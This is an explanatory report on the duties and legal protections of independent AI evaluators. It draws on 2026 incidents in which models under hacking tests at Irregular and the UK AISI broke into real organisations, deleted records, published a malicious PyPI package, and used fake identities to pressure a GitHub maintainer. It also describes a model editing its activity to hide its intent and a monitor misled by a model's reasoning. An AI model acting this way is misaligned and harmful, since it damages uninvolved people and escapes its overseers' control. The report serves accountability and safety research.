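# Duties and protections for independent evaluators who witness AI models causing harm

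## Who tests AI models from outside, and to whom they answer

An outside evaluator, or tester, is a person or organization that tests a developer's AI model without working for that developer. Testing firms, nonprofit research groups, government institutes, academics and hobbyists measure what a model can do, how it behaves when acting on its own, and whether its safeguards hold. Testers occasionally see a model cause real harm, and they have few settled rules for what to do next. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers who give testers non-public information typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and these developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

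Suppose a developer hires a small testing firm to measure how well a new model can hack. The firm signs a confidentiality agreement (also called a non-disclosure agreement, or NDA) that bars it from telling anyone but the developer what the model did. The firm then gives the model a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The practice network should have no internet access, but somebody configured it wrongly. Two weeks later, an employee of the firm reads the logs and sees that the model reached the internet, treated a bookkeeper's server as part of the exercise, guessed a password and copied a folder of client records. The bookkeeper doesn't know this happened. The employee can call the bookkeeper and breach the agreement, or write to the developer and wait for permission while the guessed password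 still works.

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the live systems of three organisations during exercises run with the testing firm Irregular. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) dates the break-ins to April, about three months before the disclosure.

### Who pays, who grants access and who can end it

The firm in the example is a contracted evaluator. Contracted evaluators work under an agreement with the developer, paid or unpaid, and normally from their own offices. Embedded evaluators also have an agreement, but they work with the developer's internal systems, often in the developer's building. Government evaluators are public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Uninvited evaluators test publicly available products without asking permission.

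Researchers use "third-party" inconsistently. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call contracted testers "second-party" and reserve "third-party" for people with no contract. But Brundage and colleagues call auditors third parties even when they work on a company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can end it |
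|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted | Usually the developer, sometimes the tester's own funders | The developer, by contract | The developer, by not renewing |
| Embedded | The developer or the tester's own funders | The developer, with internal accounts | The developer |
| Government | Taxpayers | Usually the developer, by agreement | The developer, by holding back its next model; the government, by cutting the budget |
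| Uninvited | A university, a grant-maker, an employer or nobody | Nobody in particular: the product is public | The developer, by closing the account |

Embedded evaluation is the newest of these arrangements. Apollo Research, itself an outside tester, writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers often used to get only the finished model, shortly before release. In September 2026 several leading developers promised to give outside testers earlier access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can observe a model during training, talk to staff and report incidents. It adds that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it.

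Funding is also unsettled. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture for this work while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has its own funders and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But developers still supply it with access and with tokens, the units in which they meter the use of their models, so a tester can need a developer's goodwill even without taking its money.

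Critics of embedding start from the fact that the developer appears in every row of the table's last column. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with an unqualified no, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. That is correct about formal power, but ending access can still bring a developer bad publicity if the tester is free to describe the terms it worked under. How much this deters a developer depends on how much it minds that publicity. Apollo Research obtained that freedom for a team of six that is due to spend four months inside OpenAI (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026),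 an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes further and calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that testers can count on even after unflattering findings.

### What a tester may witness

The mildest thing a tester can find is a flaw, a property of a model or system that could cause harm, whether or not it has. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, spoke of attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data. When a tester finds such a flaw, it may not have hurt anybody yet, and there is often time to fix it before it becomes public. Longpre and Appel point out that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones, so announcing it early can expose several systems to attack at once.

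A released product may already be harming its users, or people whom its users target. Longpre and Appel mention bad mental health advice and non-consensual intimate imagery. If the tester stays silent, more people may be harmed. But the tester did not start this harm and is rarely its only witness, since users, their targets and the developer can each see some of it.

People harmed by the test itself have the strongest claim on the tester. The firm in the example chose the task, ran the model and left the network open, and without the test nothing would have happened to the bookkeeper. Unlike someone who signs up for a chatbot and accepts some risk in return for using it, the bookkeeper agreed to nothing and gains nothing. The bookkeeper also has no other good way of finding out what happened. A server log may show a login from an unfamiliar address, if anyone checks, but it will not show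 that an AI model under test was behind it. Only the tester and the developer can provide that information, and it is most useful in the first days, when a new password or a warning to clients can still limit the loss.

The firm might reply that it did what the developer ordered, with a model the developer built, and that the developer should decide whom to tell. This is a reasonable argument about who should pay for the damage, but a weaker one about who should warn the bookkeeper. The bookkeeper needs the warning however the two companies divide the blame, and either company can give it.

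Evaluators can't warn third parties about harm unless someone reads the logs, so the duty to warn includes a duty to check them. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools) hacking third parties. Government testers face the same risk. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes agents in the UK institute's security tests that created fake human identities for social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information).

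### Why tests run with safeguards switched off

Developers train the models they release to refuse dangerous requests, and they add filters that watch for misuse. These safeguards interfere with capability tests, which are meant to measure the most a model can do. A model that refuses to attack a practice server gets the same score as one that doesn't have the ability. The difference matters because refusals can fail later if somebody finds a wording that gets around them, or steals the model and trains them away. So testers, and developers testing their own models, switch some safeguards off.

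In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could really do. It also concludes that the guardrails it uses in its products would have identified the activity as unsafe.

When a model is tested with its safeguards off, safety depends mostly on the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the test runs. One wrong setting there may leave nothing to stop the model from reaching someone else's server. Testing this way is defensible, because a developer who does not know what a model can do cannot choose suitable safeguards. But whoever removes a safeguard becomes responsible for preventing the harm it guarded against, and in the bookkeeper's case the firm did not meet that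 responsibility.

### The harmed, the developer and the public

Three parties have claims on the employee reading that log. One is the bookkeeper, a harmed third party (someone harmed by a model they neither developed nor tested). The bookkeeper wants to know today which server the model entered, which files it took, which password it used and who still holds the copies, and cares little about which model it was.

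The developer wants control over the details and time to check that the log is right. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private: malicious actors could use some of it, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Both reasons apply here, because a full account of the escape could show others how to reproduce it, and the developer may not have announced the model. More broadly, developers mostly choose whether to let testers in, and a developer that cannot trust testers with secrets will show them less, so the next escape may have no outside witness. Brundage and colleagues want far more outside scrutiny than exists now, but they accept that many details are legitimately confidential. They note that companies routinely share sensitive information under carefully controlled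 terms with financial auditors and with penetration testers, the hackers whom companies hire to probe their own defences.

The public can wait longer than the bookkeeper for information but needs more of it. Other companies want to know whether the same thing could happen to them, and legislators want to know how often it happens. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, so talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. If that is right, a tester's verdict that an incident was minor is not worth much on its own, and outsiders need the evidence in order to argue about it.

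These claims do not always conflict with the developer's interests. A bookkeeper who has lost client records may not want the business named in the news, and on that point would side with the developer against the public. A tester with several clients may also have used the same faulty network for another developer's test, in which case warning one client reveals something about another. Irregular declined to say whether any clients beyond the publicly known ones were affected, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026).

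Part of the conflict arises only from the way the contract is written. The bookkeeper needs to know the server, the files and the password, while the developer wants to hide the model, the method and the training. These barely overlap, so an evaluator could warn the bookkeeper within the day without giving away a secret. The warning would breach the contract only because its confidentiality terms cover everything the model did. The developer and the public are harder to reconcile because their interests conflict over the same facts. As a compromise for embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum's letter proposes letting developers redact findings, but only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.

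### Disclosure, safe harbors and the chilling effect

Some confidentiality agreements let the developer veto publication of a tester's report, while others let it redact only specified information. Anthropic kept a redaction right over METR's findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker of a product about a flaw first, then publishing after a fix or a deadline. A researcher who finds that a certain phrase makes a chatbot reveal private addresses might write to the developer and publish ninety days later, whether or not the flaw has been fixed. In AI, it is often unclear whom to write to. Carlini observed at the 2024 workshop that a weakness in a model offered through a programming interface affects the developer and every company that builds on the model. The method also suits flaws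 better than incidents, events in which a model has caused harm or acted on people or systems outside its permitted scope, because waiting ninety days does not help the people already affected.

Good-faith research is testing meant to find and correct flaws without harming others. A researcher testing whether a chatbot reveals people's addresses qualifies if she stops at the first real one and deletes it, but not if she collects ten thousand and sells them.

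A legal safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action if they follow stated rules. Longpre and Appel note that developers' terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which, read broadly, covers much ordinary testing. A developer could promise not to sue a researcher who breaks such a term by sending a chatbot thousands of questions from a script, but could still suspend her account. She therefore also needs a technical safe harbor, a developer's promise not to suspend accounts for good-faith research, because an automatic filter can flag a batch of deliberately dangerous questions as abuse.

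Where such protections are missing, fear of the consequences will probably deter people from lawful and useful testing or reporting, which is known as a chilling effect. A graduate student might read the terms of service, worry about losing the account her thesis depends on, and pick another subject. The effect is hard to measure because nobody hears of the studies that don't happen. Longpre and Appel write that many researchers do not report the flaws they find. But at the workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research, was still asking for real-life examples to show lawmakers.

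A tester that depends on a developer's goodwill may soften a report even when no one threatens it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit METR disclosed that its need for strong working relationships with companies had affected its judgment calls, and that it had in some cases left out an unflattering claim. It added that those claims were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it stands by its conclusions. The disclosure is therefore weak evidence of suppression, but better evidence of this milder pressure.

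Duties can also discourage testing. If a firm must report every unintended connection out of its sandbox and pay for any resulting damage, it may decide that testing dangerous models is not worth the risk, or read its logs less closely.

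## Irregular: one testing firm and the break-ins by four developers' models

Irregular is a security company with offices in Israel and the United States. It works as a contracted evaluator for several competing developers at once, measuring how well their models can hack. During 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the internet from Irregular's test environments and broke into the systems of organisations unconnected to the tests. Anthropic discovered the first cases in late July. The four developers then disclosed the break-ins separately, over seven weeks.

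### An open connection and a borrowed name

Before a developer releases a model, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations on it, often within 48 to 72 hours. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's account of 14 August, traces the incidents to one of these simulations. It tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into the company's production database, which holds its live data. Irregular's engineers invented the company and told the model the company's name and the internal addresses of the simulated machines.

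Irregular made two mistakes. The test machines had a working internet connection, although Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models that there was none. The invented company also had the same name as a real domain. In a small share of runs, a model searched the internet, found the real site, mistook it for part of the exercise and attacked it.

The open connection was the more serious mistake, because in two of Anthropic's three original cases the models attacked outsiders whose names had nothing to do with the exercise. It let the models reach those outsiders without breaking out of anything, whereas OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* includes a correction on this point.

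The developers and Irregular describe the first mistake differently. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes it to a misunderstanding between the two companies, while OpenAI (2026) describes a misconfigured testing environment. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites a source who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically had internet access. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured and that the company corrected this the same day.

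These accounts are compatible. Irregular sometimes leaves internet access on deliberately, because real attackers use it and a test without it is less realistic, so an engineer who saw an open connection could have assumed the client wanted it. On that reading, both companies were at fault. Irregular should have checked that the environment was closed, and a developer that writes "no internet access" into a prompt should check that this is true. Anthropic accepts that both sides could have done more, and suggests that Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had mentioned the connection.

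Irregular's explanation of the second mistake is weaker. It says that it normally checks invented names against existing companies and websites, that human oversight let this one through, and that the real domain was not widely known. It also warns that new domains can appear after a test is designed. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that these are three different causes and that Irregular does not say which one applied. The first two can go together, since a hurried check is more likely to miss an obscure site. But obscurity is a poor excuse for a security company, because a domain lookup finds an obscure site as easily as a famous one.

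### What the models did to outsiders

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It went through 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. The six runs made up three incidents.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company whose name matched the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued.

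Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malware, and the model used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic did not say in July who owned the other 14 systems, or whether it had contacted them. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

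Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Irregular gives a comparable figure, fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations and usually after hundreds of steps, to explain why nobody noticed. Logs from a hacking test are full of activity that looks like an attack, so ordinary monitoring tools flag almost everything, and there is too much for people to read. Anthropic's later experiments give this some support. One type of monitor it tested would have missed the PyPI attack, because the model's repeated assertions that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too.

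But testers didn't need to understand a model's reasoning to discover that a supposedly sealed machine could reach the internet. Anthropic says that checking every internet path before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls such checks "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The low rate is also less reassuring for a company that runs thousands of simulations for each release, because at one serious failure in 10,000, a tester with several busy clients should expect to harm somebody fairly regularly.

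The other three developers have published less. OpenAI said its model exploited a basic weakness in a real website that shared the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had not identified any effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, exploited a vulnerability to break into the systems of an organisation that Meta has not named. Meta told Maundrill (*Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, 2026) that it had learned of the break-in from Irregular and would publish a full retrospective once it had the facts. The Information reported that the model had also altered the organisation's internal environment, but ComplexDiscovery notes that Meta has not confirmed this or released a full incident report.

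Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, one by guessing passwords and the other two by using login details left in public repositories. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that the model caused no damage, that it stopped after determining that the companies were real, and that its behaviour was not misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions).

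### A fourth Anthropic incident and a changed verdict

In August, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic's staff found a set of runs with internet access that the company's first search had missed. They included a January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to four incidents and seven runs. Effort's *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026), an article hostile to Irregular, dates the announcement to 9 September.

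Irregular almost certainly built the evaluation in the January case. Anthropic did not name the firm in the part of its September assessment that introduces the case, but it wrote that one partner had built all four evaluations, and in July it had named Irregular as the partner in the first three. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no further cases as serious.

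The assessment also made one of the July incidents look worse. Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk from the company with the matching name and had deleted records. Anthropic's July post mentioned the database but not the deletion. The company's owner needs to know about the deletion because replacing a stolen credential does not restore deleted records. Anthropic may have told the owner privately before it told the public.

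In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it regretted making such strong claims based on what the models wrote. Its researchers had restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had welcomed the research model's decision to stop in July, but that model kept attacking in most of the reruns.

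Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, but still says that properly isolated environments would have prevented the incidents. Its change of mind is a reason to be cautious about the other companies' conclusions. Google's statement that Gemini stopped may be accurate, but Gemini may have stopped by chance. Irregular wrote in August that the name-collision case had shown nothing notable about any particular model, when nobody had published an experiment of this kind on the models involved.

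### Who knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Anthropic |
| April | The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic reported in July | Anthropic |
| May | Gemini enters three companies' systems | Google, through Xinhua |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic starts its review, stops its hacking tests and finds three incidents | Anthropic |
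| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organisations, and reaches two of them | Anthropic |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Late July | Irregular notifies all "relevant labs" | Irregular, through Sabin |
| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public | Anthropic |
| 4 August | OpenAI tells the public | OpenAI |
| 5 August | Meta tells the public | A US senator's letter to Meta |
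| 7 August | Irregular declines to say whether other clients were affected | Martin |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its own account | Effort |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports the January incident | Effort |
| 18 September | Google confirms its three cases | Sabin |

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, places all the incidents in May. That matches Google's account but not that of Anthropic, which had the transcripts. OpenAI referred only to "recent evaluations".

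In the bookkeeper's case the tester saw the harm first, but here Anthropic found it and told Irregular. According to Anthropic, neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review. Irregular therefore didn't hide the break-ins between January and July, but it and its clients failed to look for them.

Anthropic acted fairly quickly. It found the three incidents on a Friday and contacted the organisations on the Monday. The test runs had ended long before, so the main risk over that weekend was that someone else would use the same weaknesses. The two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. It was still trying to reach the third when it published, and by September it said it had notified everyone affected.

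Irregular also acted quickly, warning OpenAI two days after Anthropic had warned Irregular. It is less clear when the affected third parties were told. OpenAI said on 4 August that they had been notified but did not say when. Google said it had "ensured" that the three companies affected in its case were made aware, also without giving a date, so they could have learned of a break-in that happened in May at any point between July and September. The Record criticised Irregular for not saying whether it had notified third parties. Irregular did state in its post that it had ensured they were notified, but it gave no dates or numbers.

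The public waited longest to hear from Google, which confirmed its cases only when The Wall Street Journal reported them. The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping them quiet for months. If Google first heard from Irregular in late July, it probably did not know about the cases in the earlier months, and it then kept quiet for about seven weeks. That is still a long time, because three competitors had already described the same fault and little about it remained secret.

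### One tester, four rivals

Developers have good reasons to share a tester. Few companies can build realistic hacking exercises for the most capable models, and a specialist that works for several developers can learn from each. But a shared tester can also repeat the same mistake with several developers. Irregular's spokesperson told Martin in August that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", and the company later said the same of Google's. Four developers using unconnected testers would probably not have made the same mistake in the same months.

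If the developers had used separate testers, they might also have taken longer to find the problem. OpenAI and Meta both learned of their cases from Irregular, which had learned of the problem from Anthropic. Without a shared tester, Anthropic's competitors would have learned of its discovery only from its public post, and they would have had to guess whether it applied to them.

Between 27 and 29 July, Irregular used something it had learned from one client to warn another, before the first client had gone public. A strict confidentiality agreement could forbid a tester with several clients from doing this, but here it was clearly right, since the warning did not require any detail about Claude. In its post, Irregular asks for clearer ways of coordinating between organisations and for a framework, set up in advance, for sharing transcripts. OpenAI also promised clearer processes for notifying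 others of incidents. Both statements suggest that the existing arrangements were limited.

A shared tester may also be the only party that can tell a victim about every break-in. Irregular wrote that different models had attacked the real domain with the matching name, and that the case involved several of its customers. More than one developer's model therefore seems to have broken into the same website. Anthropic could tell the owner what Claude had taken, and OpenAI could do the same for its own model if its case involved that site, but neither had the other's logs. An owner who heard from only one of them might repair the damage from one break-in and never learn of another. If a tester has any duty to warn that it cannot leave to its clients, this is the clearest example.

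The same overlap makes it impossible to count the organisations harmed. None of the companies has named them, and adding the developers' totals could count one website several times.

Irregular's chief technology officer, Omer Nevo, said in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) that the company had lost no clients over the incidents and that its relationships with clients had grown stronger. The company had 50 employees and was doing more work for the major developers than a year before. The clients may have been impressed by how Irregular handled the problem, or they may have few alternatives. Either way, a tester keeps its clients' business by staying discreet about them, and the owner of a hacked website, who isn't a client, has no similar commercial influence over the tester.

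### Was Irregular entitled to stay silent?

When Martin asked Irregular on 7 August whether any other clients were affected, its spokesperson said that the investigation was continuing and that there were "no current open issues". The spokesperson would not say whether "issues" meant faulty settings or undisclosed break-ins.

There is a serious case for this refusal. An announcement that Google was affected would have revealed that Google was testing a model's hacking ability with Irregular, and would have forced Google to respond at a time its tester chose. Leaving out the name might not have helped, because reporters would have correctly guessed that "one more client" meant Google. Only a handful of developers build models at this level, and Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) already listed Google among Irregular's clients on 11 August.

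Early counts can also be wrong. Anthropic first published three incidents and later corrected the count to four, even though it had good reason to be thorough in its review. Publicity can also hurt the victims. Irregular said the domain with the matching name lacked several common security practices, so any detail that helped people identify it could have attracted real attackers before the owner fixed the problems.

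Irregular said in September that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. If Google was among them, as that statement implies, Irregular already knew on 7 August that the answer to Martin's question was yes. An unfinished investigation is a good reason to withhold a final number, but not a case that the company has already confirmed to the client concerned, so confidentiality is the only remaining justification for the refusal.

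Other people needed the information. With it, companies running similar tests could have better judged how urgently to check their own connections. Legislators were questioning too few developers. On 7 August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta about its sandboxing, its monitoring and how it authorises reduced safeguards during tests, but the senator had no reason to send Google the same letter. The lack of information also made outsiders suspicious. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio told Maundrill that three developers finding the same problem at once meant either a stunt or inattention. The discoveries coincided because Irregular had warned its clients within the same few days.

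Constantin argues that the piecemeal announcements distorted the story. They made it look as if four developers had lost control of four models, which drew attention to the models' abilities rather than to a supplier's management of one faulty test environment. Constantin is right about the cause of the open connection but understates the models' role, given what Anthropic found when it reran the transcripts.

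On balance, the refusal of 7 August was defensible. A contracted evaluator that answers every question about which clients had an accident will soon lose its clients. The owners of the hacked systems needed a warning most urgently, and Irregular and the developers could reach them privately.

The account of 14 August is harder to defend. Irregular wrote that it had timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google did not comment until five weeks later. Later in the post, it wrote that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to complete their disclosures. A reader who took the first phrase at face value would have concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only relevant customers. Perhaps Irregular meant only the customers involved in cases that were already public, in which case the statement is true but uninformative. Confidentiality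 can justify declining to answer, but not suggesting a false answer.

The post has other, similar problems. Irregular wrote that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario and that the later disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic, which had the transcripts, wrote that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Woodward pointed out that several break-ins with a shared cause are still several break-ins. He also noted that Irregular's assurance that it had found no breach of a customer's systems did not cover the organisations the models had attacked. The Record found no incident total or dates in the post.

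Besides publishing a post, Irregular disabled the faulty exercise, expanded its manual review of what models do during tests, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. A person who spoke to Semafor said it had also cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. In Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*, Nevo said the company was still working with its clients on tools to prevent damage. Irregular has promised an open white paper on how to run such tests safely, and OpenAI said it would contribute. As of mid-August, Irregular had not given a date for the paper.

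None of the contracts between Irregular and the four developers is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Irregular was forbidden to answer Martin or chose not to. Irregular said it timed its post out of "respect" for its customers' processes, which sounds more like courtesy than obligation. If the contracts forbade an answer, the developers share responsibility for the silence, because each could have released Irregular from the terms of its contract. After 5 August, only Google's permission would have made much difference.

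## The UK AI Security Institute reports on its own tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from many of the same developers as Irregular, but it has no commercial clients. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 4 August 2026, AISI announced that AI agents in one of its tests had tried to deceive and attack strangers on the internet.

### A test with the internet left on

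According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute wanted to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. It gave seven models a capture-the-flag challenge and ran it 122 times. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine that isolated it from the institute's other systems. The institute gave the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking.

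In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic's July review of its own hacking tests had found a break-in in about one run in 23,500. Part of the difference comes from the set-up, because the institute's agents knew they had internet access and Irregular's had been told they did not. The institute's runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The one-in-five rate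 therefore probably overstates how often Mythos 5 would begin such an attack without prompting from another agent.

### What the agents did to strangers

Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's long attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, where anyone could read the project's code and propose changes. The agent researched the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to approve its change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent strangers messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code.

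One of the people it argued with was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas. OODA Loop's *How a Texas student blew the whistle*, which carries the opening of a Reuters story, says Demir noticed the sabotage and posted a warning on the project's page. Two other accounts replied with detailed arguments that he was wrong. Demir stood by his warning, and the attempt failed. He assumed he had caught a human hacker until the institute contacted him.

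The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it said some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. It also admitted that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

The institute's finding of no harm is plausible, but the institute has stated it with growing confidence. In its technical report, it said that no harm had resulted "to the best of our knowledge", a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. By October, AISI (2026) wrote in a follow-up, without that qualifier, that no real-world harm was caused. Further investigation may justify the firmer wording. But a tester can confirm harm from its logs more easily than it can rule harm out, because the logs may not show what a stranger did with a file after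 receiving it. The finding also leaves out the time that Demir and the maintainer spent defending a project against a government test they had not agreed to.

### From the alert to the public report

The out-of-scope activity began on Saturday 25 July. On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test started reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code proposal. Within about an hour, the institute had ended every run and isolated the machines. The shutdown helped the strangers most because it stopped further messages and files from reaching them, but it did not deal with those already sent.

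Later that day the institute cut off all its users' access to the models under test and briefed national authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on cyber defence. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports these details, drawing on the technical report. The briefing was a precaution. If the malicious code had entered the software, everyone who used it would have needed a warning, and the NCSC is better placed to give one than a testing team. The briefing did not itself warn the people the agent had targeted.

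Over the following days, the institute reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers. Before publishing, it told GitHub what had happened. GitHub suspended the account the agent had created, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and worked with the institute to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with. The clean-up mattered because instructions the agents had planted for other AI systems could still do damage after the test. Going through GitHub also made sense because it can contact account owners, who often can't be identified from their usernames. The institute approached other affected parties itself.

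Its post doesn't date any of these notices, so a GitHub user could have heard on the afternoon of 28 July or a week later. That difference mattered for anyone who had received a malicious file. Demir had already seen through the attack, so for him the notice mainly explained what had happened and who was responsible.

The institute notified OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert and one day before publication. The notice did little for the strangers, but it let OpenAI start examining its model's two actions. It also left OpenAI very little time to argue about the report's wording. A developer with a right to redact and several weeks to use it can influence a report much more.

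By publishing on 4 August, the institute informed people it could not contact individually. Other testers learned that an agent with open internet access might try to manipulate people, and maintainers learned what such an attempt looked like. The institute named both developers and said how many of the actions each developer's model had taken. When a reporter asked Irregular on 7 August whether other clients were affected, the company would not say.

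### What the institute admitted about its own design

AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the incident. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to the false conclusion that it could not solve the challenge within the intended task. AISI had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people, because this had not clearly been necessary before. It also had not built real-time monitoring for the test, so the alert came from general security monitoring after the activity had begun.

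The institute also said that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges, where agents were practising attacks with the filters off. This is its most damaging admission, because it means the institute knew how to limit internet access and had not done so where the risk was greatest.

The institute also had some warning, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, four days before the trouble started on Saturday. That was a different kind of failure, but it showed that a hacking test could reach outsiders. By Friday 24 July, Anthropic had also found that Mythos 5 had attacked outsiders through PyPI. If Anthropic had immediately alerted everyone else testing Mythos 5, the institute might have closed its internet connection in time. AISI's post mentions no such warning. Developers who find that a model has attacked outsiders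 should probably warn its other testers as urgently as they warn the victims, because those testers' own tests may lead to more attacks.

Outside experts disagreed about the test's design but agreed that it needed monitoring. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, NCSC founder Ciaran Martin says, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, considers the experiment good science and reasonable practice and thinks the institute was right to disclose it, but he also thinks purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Without it, the institute depended on luck to detect the problem when it did. The agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, and Tor traffic is conspicuous. If ordinary connections had worked, the alert might have come much later. The institute's description of the test as a "controlled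 evaluation" is therefore too generous.

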